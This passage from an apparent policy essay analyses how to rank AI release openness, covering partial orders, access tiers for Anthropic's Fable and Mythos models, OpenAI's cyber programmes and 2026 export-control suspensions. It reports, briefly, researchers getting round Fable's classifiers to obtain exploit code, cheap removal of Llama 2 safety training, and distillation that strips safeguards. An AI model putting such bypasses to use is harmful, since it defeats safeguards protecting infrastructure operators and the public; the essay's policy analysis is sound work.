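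The evidence for the last step in the malicious-use ratings, from downloadable to fully open models, is also weaker than it looks. Brammer supports the high rating for fully open models by citing researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. But Meta had released that model's weights without its training data, so the experiment shows what people can do with a downloadable model and gives no reason to rate fully open models as riskier.

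The matrix leaves out benefits and costs, which need not follow the same order. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a game in which one company builds a general model and chooses its openness, ω, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). A second company fine-tunes the model and raises its performance from α₀ to α₁. The second company's costs are

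(α₁ − α₀)²/ω + cα₁ω

The first term is the cost of improving the model, which falls as openness rises. The second is the cost of running it, which rises with openness because users of open models pay for their own computing; c sets the size of that cost. If α₀ = 0.75, α₁ = 1 and c = 0.25, the total is about 0.31 at ω = 0.25, 0.25 at ω = 0.5 and 0.31 at ω = 1, so partial openness is cheapest for this company. The formulas are assumed, but the law firm faced the same trade-off when choosing between DeepSeek's website and its weights.

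Partial openness can also be the worst choice. Qiu and colleagues cite a related model by Xu and colleagues in which companies that adapt an AI model early hold back their improvements to outcompete companies that adapt it later. At intermediate levels of openness, this can leave developers, adapters and consumers all worse off than if the developer had released nothing.

### Ordering by one criterion

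The simplest remedy is to state one criterion and order the levels by it alone, for example whether the developer can withdraw what it has released. Developers can revoke query, modular and fine-tuning access, but they can't withdraw papers or downloads, even gated ones. Under this criterion, paper publication moves from near the closed end of Brammer's gradient to the same group as fully open models.

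This order is easy to defend but coarse. It separates revocable from irrevocable releases, with fully closed models set apart because there is nothing to withdraw, and it does not distinguish a chat window from a fine-tuning service. Ranking by how many people could use a model without technical skills would give a different order, with a free chat website at the top and downloadable weights well below it. A label such as "more open" is therefore of little use until the analyst says which criterion it refers to.

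### Ordering by several criteria at once

A partial order keeps several criteria and ranks only the pairs on which they agree. *The Interplay between QSAR/QSPR Studies and Partial Order Ranking*, an article from chemistry, states the rule. Item A ranks above item B if A scores higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. If A is higher on one criterion and B on another, they are incomparable. In symbols, where pᵢ is an item's score on criterion i:

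B ≤ A if and only if pᵢ(B) ≤ pᵢ(A) for every i

Four yes-or-no criteria are enough to show how this works for releases: whether outsiders can query the model, fine-tune it, hold its weights, and learn how the developer trained it. For simplicity, the table assumes that a paper and a modular API reveal the same training information and that the open-weight model comes with none.

| Release | Query | Fine-tune | Hold weights | Training information |
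|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No | No | No | No |
| Paper | No | No | No | Yes |
| Query API | Yes | No | No | No |
| Modular API | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning API | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mathematicians draw a partial order as a Hasse diagram, in which a line going up from one item to another means that the upper item ranks higher:

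```
               Fully open
              /          \
    Open weights           \
          |                  \
   Fine-tuning API       Modular API
              \         /         \
               Query API          Paper
                      \          /
                      Fully closed
```

One release ranks above another if it offers everything the other does. Open weights rank above the fine-tuning API, which ranks above the query API. Researchers learn more from the modular API but can do more with open weights, so neither ranks above the other.

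The diagram ranks 16 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven releases and leaves five incomparable. Paper publication can't be ranked against query access, fine-tuning access or open weights, and modular access can't be ranked against fine-tuning access or open weights. A numbered gradient has to rank these five pairs as well, but the four criteria give no basis for doing so. Ranking them requires deciding whether knowing how a developer trained a model matters more than being able to use or change it.

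This method also works for criteria with more than two grades. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024), a survey of partially ordered sets, notes that analysts can compare items on several ordinal scales without turning the grades into numbers or combining them into one index. They therefore don't have to decide, for example, how many points of documentation equal one point of access.

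A partial order leaves some pairs of models unranked. Adding a criterion can make a ranked pair incomparable, but it can never make an incomparable pair comparable. If the table had a column for freedom from restrictions on use, an open-weight model with a permissive licence would no longer rank below a fully documented one with a restrictive licence. A partial order with 20 criteria might rank almost nothing, so analysts do best to keep only the few criteria that their decision depends on.

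### Treating the levels as names

The third remedy is to give up on order and treat the levels only as labels. An analyst can still count the models at each level and say which level is most common. Labels also work for staged release, which describes what a developer did but has no fixed position in any ordering.

Treating the levels as unordered names loses the information that, by Solaiman's and Brammer's definitions, a fully open model offers more than a fully closed one. Unordered names make most sense when the levels come from a typology that mixes schedules, papers and forms of access, or when readers only need to tell the cases apart.

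### Why averaging the numbers goes wrong

Averaging the level numbers of a group of models can hide differences in access. For example, a world with one fully closed model (Level 0 in Brammer's scheme) and one fully open model (Level 6) averages 3, as does a world with two models that both offer modular API access (Level 3). But people can download a model only in the first world, and its developer can never take it back.

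The average also depends on how finely the typology divides the gradient. If Brammer added a fine-tuning level between modular access and gated downloads, fully open would become Level 7. The first world would then average 3.5 and the second would still average 3, so the first would appear more open, although none of the four models had changed.

Stevens showed that the median is safer than the mean for ordinal data, because the item in the middle stays in the middle under any relabelling that preserves order. That helps only if every level can be ranked against every other. In the diagram above, paper publication, query access and fine-tuning access have no middle item, because paper publication ranks neither above nor below the other two.

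Placing the levels on a continuous line raises the same difficulty. Qiu and colleagues do this, and call their single measure of openness, ω, "a modeling abstraction". Their formula divides by ω, so the spacing between levels affects the results. Moving API access from 0.4 to 0.5 would cut the calculated cost of a given improvement by a fifth, even though the API itself would be unchanged. The model can illustrate how incentives might work, but its values for ω don't measure how open real releases are.

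Some statisticians think that rules against averaging are too strict. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson argue that the right method depends on the question, not on the type of scale. They retell Frederic Lord's story about a professor accused of selling unusually low football numbers to first-year students. The numbers only identify players, but averaging them is a sensible way to check whether the students got low ones. Velleman and Wilkinson add that scientists have often learned useful things from averages that the rules forbid.

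Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that treating ordinal grades as ordinary numbers can show differences that do not exist, hide real ones, or reverse which group appears to score higher. They also show that there is no sure way to detect these errors using the same analysis. They recommend statistical models designed for ordered categories instead.

Velleman and Wilkinson's standard is the more generous one, but average release levels still have trouble meeting it because it is hard to name a question that the average can be used to answer. Someone worried about misuse wants to know how capable the most open model is. A company that fears losing its supplier wants to know whether it could switch to a model it can run itself. Both questions have different answers in the two worlds above, even though the average is 3 in each.

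## Who gets access, to what, and on which terms

Release levels are hard to order partly because each one involves several choices. A company that opens an API must decide which customers to accept, which functions to give them, which requests to block, how much to charge and when to cut someone off. Two companies can make all five choices differently and both count as offering API access. A developer that publishes weights has fewer choices left. It can pick a licence, but once the weights are out, nobody can take the copies back, and the price of hardware limits who can run the model.

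### Available and accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people can use it. Solaiman's gradient, published two years earlier, covers only availability.

"Beyond Release: Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems" divides access into three axes. Resourcing is the hardware and money people need to run, query or adapt a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, fine-tuning, the skill a user needs, the licence, and any rules about the user's age or country. Utility is what the model offers people who can reach it, such as the languages it handles, whether it accepts images, and how recent its training data is.

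Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a downloadable model that few people can run. At its original precision, each of its 405 billion weights takes up two bytes, so the weights fill 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips. The longest input the model accepts needs another 123 gigabytes, which raises the number to 12. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost about $300,000, not including servers, electricity or staff. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the cost of the chips to about $200,000.

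Fine-tuning all of Llama's weights takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, or about 41 of the same chips, which would cost over $1 million. Narrower fine-tuning methods are much cheaper but can perform worse.

Most people who want to use Llama would do better to buy access from a company that already runs it. In early 2025 this cost $5 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of input and $16 per million tokens of output. The $300,000 for chips would have bought almost 19 billion tokens of output, so owning the hardware made financial sense only for very heavy users. Others might still have wanted it for privacy.

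Prices did not follow release levels. The cheapest of the four models, DeepSeek v3, was open-weight and cost at most $0.27 and $1.10, while the most expensive, OpenAI's GPT-4, was closed and cost $10 and $30. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also closed, cost $3 and $15, slightly less than the open-weight Llama.

The same four models differed even less in technical usability. All had a chat interface, an API, some way to fine-tune them and a customised licence. On utility, Solaiman and colleagues list Swahili as a language of DeepSeek v3 and GPT-4, but not of Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One open-weight model and one closed model would therefore have served a Swahili speaker better than the other two.

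These figures are for the best models of early 2025, and both prices and models have changed since. They are also a poor guide to small models. DeepSeek published smaller versions of R1 that run on a personal computer, and these are at the same release level as a model that needs a rack of chips.

ChatGPT is the opposite case, a closed system that people with no technical training can use. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman asked the audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one. Far fewer had hosted one. She also pointed out that ease of use helps people with bad intentions. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on January 1, 2025 had used ChatGPT to work on his plan. Solaiman attributes this to the simple interface rather than anything special about the model.

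The three axes are more useful for finding out whether a particular group could use a model today than whether it could still use it next year. Solaiman and colleagues discuss monitoring and revocation separately, as problems of managing a system at scale. A planner relying on a model for several years needs to treat withdrawal as a fourth axis.

### One model in two versions

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it says are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and offers Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, only to users it has vetted.

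Anyone with a paid Claude subscription or an API account can use Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards check requests and send many of those about cybersecurity or biology to less capable models. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

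Outside the restricted subjects, the two versions perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. Which version an accountant uses makes practically no difference, but for someone who tests the security of banks, it may determine whether the model is useful.

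People who need Mythos apply through one of two verification programmes, for life sciences or for cybersecurity. The second has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
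| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing the tools for this | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include the same models with different safeguards. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a government photo ID can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires an organisation to provide evidence of its security work, carry out background checks, and control the devices its testers use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

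Approval covers a purpose as well as a user. A company with access may use the model on its own systems, but it needs separate approval to use it for clients. Usually the company's own staff operate the model, and the clients receive only the finished report or repaired code. Approval for cybersecurity work leaves the biology safeguards in place. Some uses, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

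A company with good security and honest intentions may still be refused access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists further grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel the company to hand over its access, and the higher risk of misuse when its main customers are armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. Two equally competent security firms could therefore get different decisions because of where they operate or whom they serve.

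Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and they have the same default data terms. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention to monitor for misuse. This could deter a law firm or a hospital, although some customers have an exemption that lets them use the models with no retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

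Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to the programme at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds the limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. Governments can also intervene, as in June 2026, when Anthropic paused two earlier versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after a White House directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

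On Brammer's gradient, both versions are at Level 2, query API access. Solaiman's gradient does slightly better because it treats gating separately, and Mythos is gated while Fable is not. But gating describes only who can use Mythos. It does not show that Fable is the same model with some abilities blocked, or that Mythos has three sets of permissions.

The same model thus sits at two points at once, or more if each tier counts separately. The two versions cannot be ranked on overall openness, because Mythos lets its users do more while Fable admits more users.

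### OpenAI's programme for security professionals

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and its published examples show how much the terms can change what a user gets. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders had the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group had a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be more permissive.

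OpenAI asked the models for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The public version refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds outdated software. The version for verified defenders wrote the code and a vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for the attack to be run on a live target. The defenders' version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test server and reported what it found.

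OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The three levels therefore differed mainly in which requests the models would refuse, much as Fable differs from Mythos. This is less clear for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166. Because GPT-5.6 Sol is an older general model, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the special training and how much from a better underlying model.

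Only some of the approved customers in the top tier of OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak Red, could use GPT-6 Cyber at first, though OpenAI plans to extend it to the whole tier. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* gives the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, well above OpenAI's general GPT-6 models. Anthropic charges its vetted customers the same as the public, while OpenAI charges its vetted customers more, so a planner can't infer a model's price from how tightly its developer restricts it.

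Privacy terms vary too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that when OpenAI expanded the programme with an earlier model, it warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. This applied especially to customers who used the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knew less about who was using them and why. A security team may therefore have to choose between a more permissive model and keeping its work confidential.

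### Who sets the terms

Both companies practise what Toby Shevlane called structured access in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer provides a model's capabilities through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce the rules it writes, watch for misuse and revoke access.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would give that job to regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, with an international standards body to coordinate them. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for:

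- **AI for Learning** consists of deliberately limited systems for students and the general public. Anyone can use them anonymously, and publishing their weights is appropriate.
- **AI for Exploration** serves researchers, developers and businesses. As the systems become more capable, users may have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. Their use is recorded, and the weights are not public.

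To assign a system to a tier, the regulator looks at its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Each of these four axes points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage and safety)

Suppose a company offers schools a mathematics tutor. The purpose is educational, the stakes are low and the tutor only answers questions, so three of the axes point to Tier 1. But the company has built it on a model just below the frontier, which points to Tier 2. The tutor goes into Tier 2, because a harmless purpose cannot lower the tier that a system's capability requires, and the students may have to register.

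Fable 5.2 is a hard case for this scheme. It is one of the most capable models in the world, so a strict reading would put it in Tier 3 and reserve it for vetted organisations. But Anthropic sells it to anyone who subscribes and relies on safeguards to block dangerous requests. A regulator might treat Fable with its safeguards as a separate, less capable system, but MAIAM has no explicit rule for one model offered in two versions. The strict reading would protect against people who get round the safeguards, but it would also exclude ordinary users who want help with harmless tasks such as spreadsheets.

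MAIAM attaches conditions to a system, while Anthropic also varies them by user and by request. Anthropic's method is more precise, but it requires the public to trust a company that makes money from access to set those conditions. MAIAM would make this a public decision, but its categories would be coarser, and it would create a great deal of work for institutions that may not be ready for it. The proposal concedes that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless.

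The two approaches already overlap, since the US government helps to review applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access. In a scenario, whether a user who is refused has anyone else to ask may matter more than which approach prevails.

### How many dimensions a scenario can carry

Separating all these choices gives scenario writers too many combinations to work with. If each of the five choices has three options, there are 3⁵ = 243 kinds of access, and access is only one of the uncertainties in a scenario set. Workshop participants can't keep that many in mind, so a cruder variable may be better if they would ignore a precise one.

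Some combinations of these choices are impossible. Suppose each of the five choices has only two options: anyone or approved users, queries or downloadable weights, safeguards or none, cheap or expensive, revocable or irrevocable. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. But people who download weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back, so only the choices about users and price remain open, which leaves four combinations. If users can only query a hosted model, access is always revocable, which leaves eight. The total is 12, which is still too many.

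Planners need to keep only the dimensions that would change a decision. They can test each dimension by varying it alone and asking whether they would still choose the same plan. The health ministry that wants to build its appointment system on a foreign company's API needs to know who can withdraw the service and what it might cost, but it can ignore the rules for security testers. Those rules may be critical for the operator of a power grid, because they affect whether defenders and attackers can use the strongest models. A price difference of a few dollars per million tokens would hardly matter to the operator.

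This works well for one organisation with one decision to make, but less well for a government that wants a single scenario set for many departments, because each may need different dimensions and the list grows again. The government could combine the dimensions into one score, as MAIAM does with its four axes, but the score would hide the reasons behind it. A planner who sees only that a system is in Tier 3 can't tell whether it is there because it is very capable or because it controls an aircraft.

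## How a model moves between levels over time

Access to a model can change within days. Solaiman's charts record only each system's starting level, which suits a history of releases. Scenario writers need to know a model's level at a given time and which levels it could move to next, so they do better to treat access as a sequence of levels over time.

In a planned opening, the developer widens access. In an unplanned opening, somebody else does, usually by leaking the weights. In a withdrawal, the developer or a government takes access away.

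### Openings, planned and unplanned

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019, as planned, and used the intervals for its own research and for research with outside partners. Solaiman notes that OpenAI also released its image generator DALL·E 2 gradually, first through hosted access only and then, seven months later, through an API.

In 2022, somebody leaked Stable Diffusion's weights 12 days after Stability AI began to offer hosted access. The company already planned to publish the weights, so the leak left it less time for safety work but did not change the model's final release level.

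A leak moved Meta's LLaMA from gated to public download. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Solaiman had also called gated downloads unreliable in February. An approved user can share a screen, lend a password or send the files to someone else, and the developer cannot monitor all of this. She still thinks gating helps somewhat, because it makes sharing harder.

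Knowledge of a model can leak too. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). Until then Mythos had been at the most closed point of Solaiman's gradient, where outsiders do not know that a model exists.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

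On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The roughly 50 initial partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as well as about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic worried that the model's skill at finding software flaws would also help attackers, and it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

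On June 2 Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that general release would need very robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

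A week later Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. The two were versions of the same model, an arrangement Anthropic still used in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable's safeguards relied on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic expected them to redirect a request to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions.

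The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On June 12, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

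The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the finding narrow and objects that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the public evidence about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the technique was minor. But if the tests were sound, the ability that had caused the alarm was still available in other models after the directive.

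Access came back in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not mention Fable. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June and that partners abroad had to keep waiting.

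The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer.

Anthropic brought Fable back with a newly trained classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it would release future models. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The model returned to its June 11 release level, but on stricter terms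 and with a known risk that users would lose access again.

How much this mattered to an ordinary customer is debatable. The health ministry would hardly have rebuilt its appointment system around a three-day-old model, and it could have used Opus 4.8 in the meantime. Some companies may have had less choice, because their software switches to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, advises businesses to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model without their knowledge. It describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Some European lawmakers called the power behind it a "kill switch". They were thinking more of a future order covering models that their hospitals and banks already relied on than of those 19 days.

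### Who moves a model

The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but it became a ban for everyone because Anthropic could not identify them. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5. The effect of such an order thus depends on what a company knows about its users, so a scenario in which governments restrict AI by nationality should specify whether companies can identify their users.

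Governments can also try to limit access to a model before its release. On June 25, 2026, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

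OpenAI agreed and the next day began a preview for around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents the limited access as a short-term step toward wider release. It argues that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the models in early July and OpenAI set their general release for July 9.

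OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, while Anthropic's was not. In the last days of June the two restrictions looked much the same to everyone else, since only government-approved organisations could use either company's newest flagship. The legal difference could matter a lot in a longer dispute, because a company can refuse a request. But the government made its request to OpenAI less than two weeks after forcing the company's main rival to switch off its best products, so it is hard to know how free OpenAI felt to refuse.

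A shortage of chips can also lead developers to narrow access, even when nobody is worried about safety. Before the directive, Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until June 22 and to charge subscribers separately for it after that, because it expected very high demand and wasn't sure it had enough capacity.

Access changed so often in June 2026 that it is difficult to describe for the month as a whole. On June 8, about 200 organisations could use Anthropic's most capable model. On June 10, anyone with a paid account could use the version with safeguards. On June 20, no customer could use either version, and on June 28, more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos. Scenarios for 2030 don't need this much precision, but each description of access needs a date. It also helps to say whether the arrangement is settled or a temporary result of a dispute. The arrangement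 of June 28 lasted four days. The split between a public Fable and a restricted Mythos has lasted much longer, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split for the 5.1 versions in September.

### A transition table

Many of these moves went in both directions, but no developer has ever got published weights back. The table below shows which moves are possible between five states, each defined by the deepest access that anyone outside the developer has. Rows give the current state and columns the next one. Possible moves are labelled "reversible" or "irreversible" according to whether the developer could undo them.

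| From / to | No outside access | Hosted, approved users | Hosted, anyone | Weights, approved users | Weights, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No outside access** | – | Reversible | Reversible | Hard to reverse | Irreversible |
| **Hosted, approved users** | Reversible | – | Reversible | Hard to reverse | Irreversible |
| **Hosted, anyone** | Reversible | Reversible | – | Hard to reverse | Irreversible |
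| **Weights, approved users** | Only if recipients cooperate | Only if recipients cooperate | Only if recipients cooperate | – | Irreversible |
| **Weights, anyone** | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | – |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, so they move through the table together. On June 9 the model moved from the first row to the third, because anyone could use Fable. It returned to the first row on June 12, then moved to the second on June 26 and back to the third on July 1. All of these moves are among the six that are freely reversible.

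The fourth row is the least certain. A developer can ask approved users to delete its weights, and a university bound by a contract would probably comply. But the developer cannot easily check whether anyone kept a copy, and one copy is enough for a leak like LLaMA's.

A model that enters the bottom row stays there, so even a small yearly risk of entering it adds up over a long scenario. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody leaks or publishes a particular model's weights. The chance that they are still private after n years is 0.9ⁿ, or about 59% after five years and 35% after ten. The 10% figure is invented, and the real risk depends on the developer's security and ends if the developer deletes every copy. Still, a scenario in which the weights of many old models stay private for decades needs to include an explanation of how this happens.

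Calling access "reversible" may also overstate how much a developer can take back. Anthropic could shut its partners out of Mythos, but they kept their knowledge of the flaws they had already found. Users can also collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic uses classifiers to look for this in Fable, because distillation could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards, even though the weights never leave the server.

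A government can still forbid the use of published weights, and a bank or a hospital would probably obey. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one plausible chokepoint, since a model like Llama 3.1 405B is of little use to people who can't buy or rent the chips to run it. Hardware controls would do much less to restrict small models that run on a laptop.

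Writers can check a draft scenario against the table one step at a time. Suppose that in the draft, developers publish powerful weights in 2027 and an international agreement "closes" those models in 2029. The second step is in the bottom row, so the writers have to change it. The agreement could instead ban new releases and punish companies that use the old models, while criminals and some hobbyists keep running their copies. This changes the scenario, particularly for anyone planning cyber defences.

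### If new open-weight releases stopped

Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot apparently release the weights of their best. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an American exception. If the Chinese government ended these releases, most of the strongest open-weight models would have no successors.

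In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed new export limits at meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for tighter control. On July 17 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers concluded that the limits would not go ahead.

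Webster disagrees with them because the same speech also called for security and control. He thinks Beijing could stop the releases but had not decided how to balance openness against security and control. Openness benefits China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world. It may also bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and it helps start-ups attract investors and staff. It suits companies that are short of chips, since people who download a model supply their own computing power. Cheap open models also undercut the prices of the big American companies.

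Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will turn against open weights once dissidents can use them to organise. Chinese internet platforms check users' identities and monitor what they post, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to reach a large audience, with or without AI. He finds it more plausible that Beijing will turn against open weights because models become good enough at hacking to threaten China's own interests. That risk had evidently not changed Beijing's position by August, because the releases continued.

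China's draft rules of October 16 favour openness on the whole. They would add 23 AI technologies, including some large models, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. For large models, the draft sets thresholds of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). It would ban the export of large models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and restrict the export of models of any size trained on "important data".

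In an interview published with the draft, though, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that open-source releases would get nearly automatic licences and that the rules would not cover technology that is already public (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). On October 22, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration and could release models openly and license them abroad.

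The Chinese draft would allow the foreign access that the American directive cut off. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using even a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, and the controls would apply when the technology itself goes abroad. This makes sense because Chinese companies can switch off a foreign customer's API access later, but they can't take back a model's weights after releasing them.

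The October rules make a sudden stop look less likely than it did in July, but they also add a step at which one could happen. Once companies have to register a model before exporting it, officials can slow down or refuse a licence that used to be automatic. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. Beijing could therefore delay releases instead of banning them, letting companies publish a model's weights only after it has dropped out of the top ten.

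If Beijing stopped all new open-weight releases at the start of 2028, a law firm that had already downloaded R1 or a later model could keep using it. But to use a newer Chinese model, the firm would have to send its contracts to the developer's servers. Open-weight models would fall further behind the best closed models unless developers elsewhere, such as Mistral or OpenAI, released competitive open-weight models.

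The stop would do little about existing dangers. If a model published in 2027 could help someone break into a power company, it could still do so in 2029, although the company might have repaired the flaws by then. The stop would only keep more dangerous abilities out of circulation. It would hurt users who need current models much sooner than attackers who could manage with an old one.

Beijing could end such a stop at any time, but it could not undo a release. A government that is unsure about the risks therefore has some reason to wait and learn more, though it would lose users to foreign competitors in the meantime. A scenario can include such a stop without any impossible moves, because published models keep their release level and only new models are kept on their developers' servers.

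## From the release of one model to the access state of a world

Planners can get from the release levels of single models to a description of a whole world in at least three ways. They can take the level of the most capable model, find the most open level at which people can get a particular capability, or look at how people actually use AI. The three rules disagree about late 2026:

| Rule | Answer for late 2026 |
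|---|---|
| Level of the most capable model | Fully closed, because the strongest models are still inside the companies that built them |
| Most open level for a given capability | Downloadable for the general abilities of GPT-5, but restricted to vetted users for the strongest hacking skills |
| Distribution of use | Mostly chat windows and APIs, with open-weight models behind some of the APIs |

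### Why the rules disagree

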